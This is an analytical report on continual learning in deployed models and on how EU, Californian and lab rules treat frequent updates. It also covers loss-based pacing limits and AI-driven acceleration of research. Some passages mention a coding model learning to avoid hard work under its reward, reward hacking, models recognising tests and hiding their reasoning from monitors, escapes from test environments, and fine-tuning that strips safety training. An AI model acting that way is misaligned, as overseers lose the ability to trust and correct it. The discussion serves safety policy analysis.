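The fast developer has far fewer faulty hours than a slow one that has to wait five weeks for a repair. But a slow developer can usually roll back to the previous version, in which case it has fewer faulty hours than the fast one, unless the fast one also notices faults quickly. Fast repair therefore helps most with faults that monitoring reveals within hours. It does little for harm that builds up gradually or affects few users, which may take weeks to notice however fast training is.

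Fast update cycles have a clearer advantage when the fault was there from the beginning. If someone discovers a new way to make a model reveal private data, and every earlier version has the same weakness, the developer has no safe version to roll back to. A developer that can train and test a repair the same day protects its users sooner, and a law that required weeks of evaluation first would leave them exposed in the meantime. The repair still needs testing, because it might teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

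### Which updates the rules count

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so fine-tuning counts as well as pretraining. The Act's preamble refers to work done before deployment, so updates to a model already in use may not count. If they do, the hypothetical Composer from earlier would cross the threshold after about 7,400 updates, which would take more than four years.

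A company that modifies another developer's model can reach a different limit sooner. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a company generally becomes the legal provider of the modified model once the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. Its duties then cover only the modification. The hypothetical Composer would reach this limit after about 1,000 updates, or seven months. However, the guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification", and it isn't obvious whether 1,000 updates count as one modification or 1,000.

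A company may pass the one-third mark in the large training run before release. Cursor has said that post-training for Composer 1.5 used more compute than pretraining, so if another company made the base model, Cursor had passed the mark before the first live update. The guideline does not apply when a company such as OpenAI updates its own models, because the Commission treats all of a developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Developers who sign it agree to update their safety report when a change materially undermines its conclusions, and in most cases at least every six months for their most capable models.

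California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, but the law leaves the decision to them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar.

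Some developers have set more definite triggers for themselves. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from 2024, aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, though the company has since rewritten it. If its training methods didn't improve, the hypothetical Composer would need about 9,000 updates to quadruple its compute, so it would reach the six-month limit first, after about 870 updates. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 can cover incremental updates if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, but a developer can discover such a gain only by testing.

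| Rule | What triggers duties or a new assessment | Do small updates add up? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | yes, in compute, with some doubt after deployment |
| EU guidelines on modification | more than a third of the original model's compute | unclear |
| EU Code of Practice | a material change, or usually six months | yes, through the time limit |
| California's SB 53 | a new or substantially modified model above 10^26 operations | yes, in compute; the developer judges changes in behaviour |
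| Anthropic's 2025 policy | four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | yes |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | an unexpectedly large gain in capability | no running total |

Where these rules add up small updates, they count compute or time, neither of which is a good measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Qi and colleagues found that ten harmful examples could undo much of a model's safety training. For the hypothetical Composer, one pass over ten examples of 500 tokens would take about 10^15 FLOP, or one three-billionth of its pretraining compute. A compute rule sensitive enough to catch such an update would be useless for anything else.

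### Approving a plan of changes in advance

Medical regulators in the United States have faced a similar problem for longer. When a manufacturer changes the software in an approved device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects it to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Like the testing routine, this process uses a fixed reference version. The manufacturer compares the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, rather than the most recent one, and considers the combined effect of all changes since.

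Medical software that learns from new data would constantly need new clearance if each retraining counted as a significant change. Since 2022, US law has therefore allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in their application for a device. The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the changes. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application.

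For instance, a plan for software that detects strokes in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 90 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms than the authorised version. It could also state how the manufacturer would withdraw an update that did badly in hospitals. Extending the software to brain tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

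A similar plan for Composer could allow updates from user reactions as long as the drift from a reference version, the rate of unsafe code and the share of dangerous requests refused all stayed within limits. The regulator would review the testing procedure once instead of reviewing 34 versions a week, and the developer could still fix problems quickly.

The comparison has weak points. The stroke software has one purpose, and doctors can establish whether a patient had a stroke. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose assistant, so no plan could name every skill that an update might damage. GPT-4o's update would have passed a plan that did not mention sycophancy, just as it passed OpenAI's required tests. In addition, no agency in the United States has to approve a general-purpose model before release, so there is none to approve a plan for changing it. The approach looks most promising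 for narrower products, such as coding tools.

### Compute thresholds when training gets cheaper

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a level of performance that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach today will take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two years, well below the EU's threshold. To keep track of the same capability, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold.

As training budgets grow, more models exceed regulatory compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP. It projected that about 30 notable models would exceed that level by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either deal with many models or raise the threshold.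 Raising it would keep the workload manageable but would exempt models as capable as those that prompted the rule.

The projection counts only new training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model. Epoch AI notes that some policies might count each deployed variant separately. Under such a policy, a single product updated every five hours would count as about 1,750 variants a year.

The projection also assumed that developers near the frontier would keep using more compute. At least one of them, Anthropic, has used less than outsiders expected. Most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. 机器之心 reports that these included models that advanced the frontier of capability, and credits the disclosure to Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, rather than Kaplan. If the company's figures include everything that California's definition does, most of that year's Claude models fell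 below the state's threshold for a frontier model. Many could still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is a tenth of California's. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

Compute thresholds remain useful as a first filter, because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. For later decisions, regulators need measurements of the model itself. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI called in September for mandatory national requirements based on capability.

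### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. In September he argued that no company had solved alignment, or making models act as people intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November he proposed that developers commit not to train models below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor them well enough. Developers would agree in advance on a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning, and a new limit would apply once they reached it.

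He prefers a limit on loss because loss measures what training has achieved, whatever methods the developer used. He argues that AI systems might discover a series of large improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably could not keep up. A loss limit would account for such improvements, while a compute limit would miss them because the developer could build a much stronger model with the same chips. Mowshowitz quotes a similar view from Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, that loss is a much better basis than compute because much of the acceleration comes from efficiency.

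OpenAI's best models had reached a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not claim to know what they will be. At the pace METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach those levels in five to six months. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That makes it hard to justify any particular number as the safe place to stop, but it is also a reason to stop at some point and examine the models.

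Pachocki himself lists four difficulties with using loss as the measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also leaves out progress made after pretraining, most notably the development of models that reason in writing. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so as models approach it, smaller improvements in loss will mean larger gains in ability. Under the formula used earlier to convert loss into effective compute, lowering loss from 0.76 to 0.69 takes 2.5 times as much effective compute if the minimum is 0.3, but 25 times as much if it is 0.6. Developers who agreed on a loss figure would therefore not know how much progress they were allowing.

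In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call a loss limit good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They consider it harder to evade than a promise to write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that a model is safe. But they point out that a developer could evade it by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose the letter begins one token in 1,000, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of e^−100. These tokens add 0.1 to the average loss, so a model that would otherwise have a loss of 0.66 would have a loss of 0.76 and be nearly as useful. A little extra training could restore the letter later.

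Before Pachocki's post, Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, warned against blindly trusting perplexity when choosing between models. A model's average score over many tokens can improve while it still gets the one token that matters wrong. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief says that different developers' scores are not directly comparable, and Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. An independent body could solve part of the comparison problem by holding a secret test text and reporting results in bits per byte. But according to Reuters, cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

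Even simpler promises are already hard to verify. Anthropic says it has postponed its next pretraining run from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders saw neither date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is sufficient. A loss limit would have the same weakness if each company measured its own models in private.

### Anthropic's reply

When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, he welcomed shared measures for slowing development. But he thinks loss is an inadequate basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, he gave the example that a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also expects developers to find ways around any single target. He warns that a limit on pretraining could push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where faulty rewards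 can directly teach a model to pursue a high score.

He would instead combine capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors inside the companies. He also wants developers to wait before using a new model to build its successor.

The disagreement is partly about whether better pretraining makes models harder to control. Kaplan cites automated tests in which Anthropic's larger recent models behaved badly less often than its smaller ones, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He cautions that the models' growing ability to recognise tests makes this result harder to interpret. He also concedes that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling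 its written reasoning when told to. These points support Pachocki's worry about relying on written reasoning. Kaplan still believes that separate monitoring models can catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment, if they improve along with the models they watch.

Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is decisive for continual updating. A limit on pretraining loss would not restrict Cursor's live updates, because they are reinforcement learning. A developer that had reached the limit could leave the base model unchanged and use its spare chips for learning from users. The limit's effect would therefore depend on how much a model can improve that way.

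## Judging whether learning in deployment would change what models can become

Researchers disagree about how much a model can gain by learning from its users, partly because they mean different kinds of gain. The table distinguishes four claims, and its last column gives the simpler explanation that a test of each claim has to rule out.

| Claim | Test | What could match it without live learning |
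|---|---|---|
| Models stay current | questions about last week's events | web search, or a newer release |
| Models become skilled at particular jobs | the same job after a month of work | notes and a long context |
| Many copies pool their experience | a job that only other copies have done | one offline training run on all the records |
| Models gain abilities that pretraining cannot give | problems the base model fails in thousands of attempts | a larger pretraining run |

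### Staying current

Updating a model can teach it recent facts, as when self-distillation taught one about the disasters of 2025. It is still unclear how much a developer gains by updating more often.

Suppose that a model's performance falls by d points a day after each update, as libraries change and news accumulates, and that each update restores it. With T days between updates,

average shortfall = d × T ÷ 2

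If d is 0.1, monthly updates leave the model 1.5 points below its best on average, daily updates 0.05 points, and updates every five hours 0.01 points. Nearly all of the benefit comes from switching from monthly to daily updates. Unless the world changes very fast, a developer who only wants a current model has little reason to update it every few hours.

The safety risk is also fairly limited, because the developer can choose the sources and inspect them before training. The risk grows when the facts come from users, because a few users could teach the model something false.

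### Learning a job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning in language models was a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on the podcast. Both are concerned with what people learn on the job. A new bookkeeper makes mistakes in her first week, but after six months she knows which suppliers send wrong invoices and how her manager likes the accounts. A model with fixed weights carries over only its notes from one day to the next.

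Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". The researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

By early December 2026, there was little public sign that this had happened. Anthropic's own models still had fixed weights between releases. Cursor updated Composer several times a day, but its published gains were small, and nobody had shown that such a model could learn for months without losing old skills. In September, an economics paper on AI research still listed efficient learning methods that update weights during deployment as something a future system might discover. Douglas did not define "satisfying", so he could argue that better memory and longer contexts qualify, and companies may have unpublished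 results. But the forecast looks wrong if his words are read in their ordinary sense.

Other researchers doubt that models need to learn in this sense at all. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that larger systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models would transform the economy even if they never learned continually. That could be true even if Patel is right that the bookkeeper has an advantage.

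An assistant that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour would fill a 2-million-token context, the size Google offered with Gemini 1.5 Pro, in one 40-hour week. After that, software has to summarise or select what to keep, and the result depends on what it leaves out. In Li and colleagues' tests, stored experience worked almost as well as training the weights, at a fiftieth of the cost. But their web tasks were short and did not test whether notes can capture the judgement that a person develops over months.

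### Who decides what to learn

Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik think AI systems mainly lack control over their own learning. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* summarises their March 2026 paper. They describe one system that learns by observing, as in pretraining, and another that learns by acting, as in reinforcement learning. Today human engineers connect the two by choosing the data, setting the rewards and rebuilding the model when it fails. The researchers propose a third system that would decide when to observe, when to experiment and which data to focus on.

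By this standard, Cursor's frequent updates are still led by humans. For example, when Composer learned to avoid difficult work, engineers noticed and rewrote the reward.

The proposal would be expensive to carry out because the controller would improve through something like evolution, over millions of simulated lifetimes in which an agent learns from scratch. If one lifetime cost only as much as one of the hypothetical Composer updates, about $2,200, a million lifetimes would cost $2.2 billion. The paper is a research plan, so it contains no evidence yet that such a controller would work.

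*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues for learning in deployment with systems that already exist. The argument applies when the world is too complicated for a model of limited size and training to learn a perfect strategy, and when the deployed system still receives a score for what it does. A checkers program that has solved the game can stop learning, but the best system for a world that presents new situations every day never stops, because it can always learn from the next score.

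They give four reasons why the right behaviour keeps changing: the system's own actions alter its surroundings, the surroundings change by themselves, people revise their goals, and situations arise that training never covered. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, illustrates the first, because sending a driver across town to one passenger changes which drivers are near the next. In 2021, Lyft introduced a matching algorithm that updates its estimates from the results of its own decisions. The company reported that this added millions of rides and more than $30 million in revenue a year.

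Lyft tested the algorithm by switching back and forth between it and the old one, which is more convincing than a before-and-after comparison. But the improvement per ride was small. If Lyft made 300 million matches a year, $30 million comes to 10 cents a match. The algorithm also did the same job throughout. It tracked changing conditions better, which is valuable but doesn't show that a language model could learn a new profession.

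Behdin and colleagues concede that regular retraining is also a way of adapting, but they object to people deciding when and how to do it. The formula for the average shortfall suggests that this human control matters less as retraining gets more frequent. They also limit their argument to scores that developers can trust, which they say include accepted suggestions. That is too generous, because users in the earlier experiments often approved work that had failed.

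Behdin and colleagues respond to safety concerns by arguing that a fixed system becomes unsafe too, because the world changes around it. This is a good reason to update models, but a weak one for removing people from the decision. A system that chooses when to learn could change between two safety tests without anyone approving the change. Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback version in case the learner behaves unexpectedly.

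### Pooling what many copies learn

A person who learns a job can pass on only part of what she knows. Patel has argued that a model could do far better, because its copies could work in every kind of job at once and combine what they learned. If 10,000 copies each worked for one day, they would together gain 27 years of experience.

Those years would be worth less than 27 years in one career. All the copies start the day with the same weights, so many of them will make the same discoveries, and none can build on what another learned that morning. Someone who has worked for 27 years has also seen how her early decisions turned out.

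The developer can combine the copies' experience in two ways. It can collect all their records and train one model on them, as Cursor does with its users' sessions, or it can let each copy learn separately and then merge the weights. Merging is riskier. Suppose a tiny model outputs a × b, and the right answer is 1. One copy learns a = 1 and b = 1, and another learns a = −1 and b = −1. Both are right, but averaging their weights gives a = 0 and b = 0, so the merged model outputs 0. This is usually less of a problem for copies that have changed only a little from the same starting point, but merging becomes less reliable the longer they learn separately.

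Pooling also works only for lessons that hold everywhere. Every copy benefits if one learns that a programming library has a bug, but a lesson about one company's unusual name for its billing function is useless or harmful elsewhere. Pooling the records does not separate these two kinds of lesson. The developer may also have no right to share a lesson from a confidential project, even if it would be useful to others.

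There is evidence for the ordinary part of this claim. Cursor and Meta got measurable improvements from training on the reactions of many thousands of users, though a single user's reactions are too noisy to train on. For the more ambitious part to hold, a copy of a model would have to do well in a job that only other copies had practised, and do better than a model trained offline on the same records. No public experiment with a large language model appears to have tested this.

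When all copies of a model share one set of weights, a single safety test covers them all, but a harmful lesson reaches every user with the next update. Separate learning confines a harmful lesson to one customer, but the results of the test before release soon no longer apply to any of the copies. Suppose 500 companies each have an adapter that learns every night, with a one-in-1,000 chance of picking up a serious fault each time. A new fault would then appear somewhere every two days on average. The developer would have to test 500 versions a night to look for it, and each version would have too few users for complaints to reveal a rare fault.

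### Creating abilities or drawing them out

In OpenAI's post on loss, Pachocki divides AI development into two steps. Pretraining creates a model with abilities that nobody can predict. Prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning then draw out those abilities. If he is right, learning from users would make a model more reliable and better suited to its work, but larger gains in ability would have to come from new base models.

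His best example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began to appear once it upgraded to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. He also recalls that GPT-4 could already use written reasoning well, which led OpenAI to develop the ability further in its reasoning models.

Neither example settles the question. The mathematics model presumably had reinforcement learning as well as better pretraining, and OpenAI has not published results without one or the other. Pachocki himself writes that progress in algorithms can blur the line between training phases. In Anthropic's scores, o3 was 22 points above GPT-4o with nearly the same pretraining loss. That gain could be described as drawing out abilities the model already had from pretraining or as creating new ones, and the scores alone don't show which is right.

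David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, take the opposite view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a model that learns mainly from human text will have trouble going beyond what people know, and that the next large advances will come from agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. They cite game-playing programs, some of which discovered moves that human experts had not considered. But those programs had an exact score and unlimited practice, which users can't provide.

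Researchers can test the disagreement by giving a model many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problems A and B in 2 per cent of attempts each. Reinforcement learning makes the model reliable on A, raising its success rate to 90 per cent, but nearly eliminates its ability to solve B, lowering that rate to 0.01 per cent. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45 per cent on average and the base model 2 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves A but has only a 2.5 per cent chance of solving B.

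Yue, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when both had few attempts, but fewer when both had many. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, did enable models to solve problems that the base model could not. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems on which the starting model failed in every attempt.

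The two findings are compatible if short training on familiar problems mostly sharpens a model, and long training on varied ones can extend it. Khatri and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their models approached a ceiling when trained repeatedly on the same mathematics problems. Real use would then have an advantage as a source of training, because users bring new problems every day. But a developer could also generate varied problems, as Cursor does, and would know the right answers. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of learning from use and offline training with the same compute.

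For many purposes, whether an ability is new hardly matters. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task in 0.5 per cent of attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99 per cent, it completes the task in 61 per cent of attempts. A customer who could not use the model before now can, even though the model could already do every step.

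The same calculation matters for safety tests. Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous procedure in one attempt out of 1,000. A test with 100 attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success. Later training on harmless tasks that need similar skills could make the model reliable at the procedure, even if training only draws out existing abilities. If a model will keep learning after release, developers should therefore test it with many attempts and expert help, and repeat the tests after updates. If reinforcement learning does create new abilities, no test before release can put an upper limit on what the model will later be able to do.

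### Cheaper runs and faster research

Cheap training could also change models indirectly, by letting researchers try more ideas. A budget of $5 million would pay for about 2,300 trial updates of the hypothetical Composer at $2,200 each. If some of those trials lead to better training methods, the next round would cost even less. AI systems that help with the research would speed this up, and the better methods would then produce better AI systems.

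Such a loop can speed up or die away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it with a reproduction number like the one for infectious diseases. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, to a smaller one. The number depends on how strongly AI helps with research and how quickly further progress gets harder, so it doesn't pass 1 at any particular level of ability. It can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be fast for other reasons while it is below 1.

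Cycle length matters because the effect compounds. If each cycle multiplies an improvement by 1.1, the improvement grows to 1.21 times its original size in a year with two cycles and to about 3.1 times in a year with twelve. If the multiplier is 0.9, the improvement shrinks, and more cycles a year make it shrink sooner. Shorter cycles probably also have a lower multiplier, since they leave less time to find improvements. Cursor's five-hour cycle counts only to the extent that each new version of Composer helps engineers build a better successor, and learning to write shorter explanations does not help with that.

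### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same. In their model this happens if

return to research × research gain per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

A point here is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The historical relation between compute and scores gives an estimate of 6.5 for the last factor, with efficiency measured on a logarithmic scale, so gaining one point requires training to become about 15 per cent more efficient. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. After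 each 15 per cent improvement, research effort must therefore rise by another 15 per cent to keep progress at the same pace, because the easiest ideas are gone.

Progress therefore sustains itself only if each point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. The researchers estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit to productivity was uncertain and perhaps zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. To reach 15 per cent, the engineers would have needed to become more than nine times as productive.

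The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain is only 4 per cent a point. However, the threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when post-training is included. If research effort is still tripling, the threshold then drops to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent would exceed it. If research effort has been growing fivefold, the threshold rises to about 23 per cent. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may well be growing faster than before.

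The calculation makes it less likely that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun by September 2026, but it can't rule one out. It is also a weak guide to 2027, because 9 per cent is an average over 16 points and the gain per point seems to be rising. The companies hold the figures that would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their training methods improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

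### Why a fast loop might stall

AI might speed up only some parts of the research. If training cost has two equal parts and agents are good at improving only one, such as the code that keeps chips busy, then even cutting that part to nothing would only halve the total. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, code that already runs a chip at 50 per cent of its top speed can at most double that speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of progress that end when the easy part is finished.

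Compute for experiments could be another limit. METR ran six long trials in which AI agents tried to speed up the small training program used in the NanoGPT contest. In most of them, experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost. If the share is 80 per cent, cheaper training would help research more than cheaper researchers, because halving the price of compute would save 40 per cent of the total, while agents that worked for free would save only 20 per cent. METR thinks its agents ran wasteful experiments, though, so the true share may be lower.

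METR used these trials to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human experts begin to achieve more per dollar than agents. Agents tend to find easy improvements quickly and then run out, while people progress more steadily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real ones. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. METR estimates that each 1 per cent speedup takes $2,500 of human labour, so $3,000 buys a speedup of just over 1 per cent.

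That is a modest contribution to a contest in which people had already achieved a 33-fold speedup. But the trials, published in July 2026, may understate what agents can contribute. They tested agents working alone, and a researcher with an agent may do better than either alone. They also used older models than the ones companies were using by the end of the year. On the other hand, developers may have trained their models on this contest, which would make the models look more useful than they are on new problems.

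A loop could also run fast and still change little outside AI research. Optimising code is easy to check, so agents may get much better at it without getting better at work whose results are hard to judge, such as running a company. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The two routes could combine if agents discovered a method that let models learn efficiently from a few examples in use. Narrow progress in research could then quickly spread to the jobs Patel has in mind.

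### What Anthropic said in September and November

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company had not reached the point where AI systems design their own successors without human help, but that this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. On 1 September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged the risk from automated research to be low. It described the model as "well below" the company's human researchers and its effect on the speed of research as "in line with current trends". Tests by METR were consistent with this assessment.

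Two months later, the company amended its share prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic had not found that any current model crossed the threshold and was still evaluating the data. The company also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one again.

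The formal judgement therefore stayed the same, but the expectation changed from continuing a trend to possibly crossing a threshold soon. Part of the difference may come from the type of document, because a system card assesses one model, whereas a prospectus has to warn investors about what could happen next. The phrase "in line with current trends" also did not rule out accelerating research, because the trend itself can be an acceleration.

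Outside evidence suggests that more than the wording had changed. A few days after the amendment, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model did not cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects that the company could not be confident of this after METR's report. He notes that the estimate concerned a newer internal model, but considers the two models fairly close in ability.

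A factor of 1.9 is not enough to show that progress has become self-sustaining. If progress rises in proportion to research effort, this factor spread over the same 16 points is 4 per cent a point, and a factor of 3 would be 7 per cent. Both are below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 per cent. Doubling research speed would still be important even if it led to no further acceleration.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to go further. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as making this loop the core of the business plan and warning that the company would lose to its rivals without it. According to UA.News, Anthropic also warns that faster research could outpace its safety work, and it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. If all AI progress sped up by a factor of 1.9,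 a safety report renewed every six months would have to cover more than 11 months of progress at the old pace.
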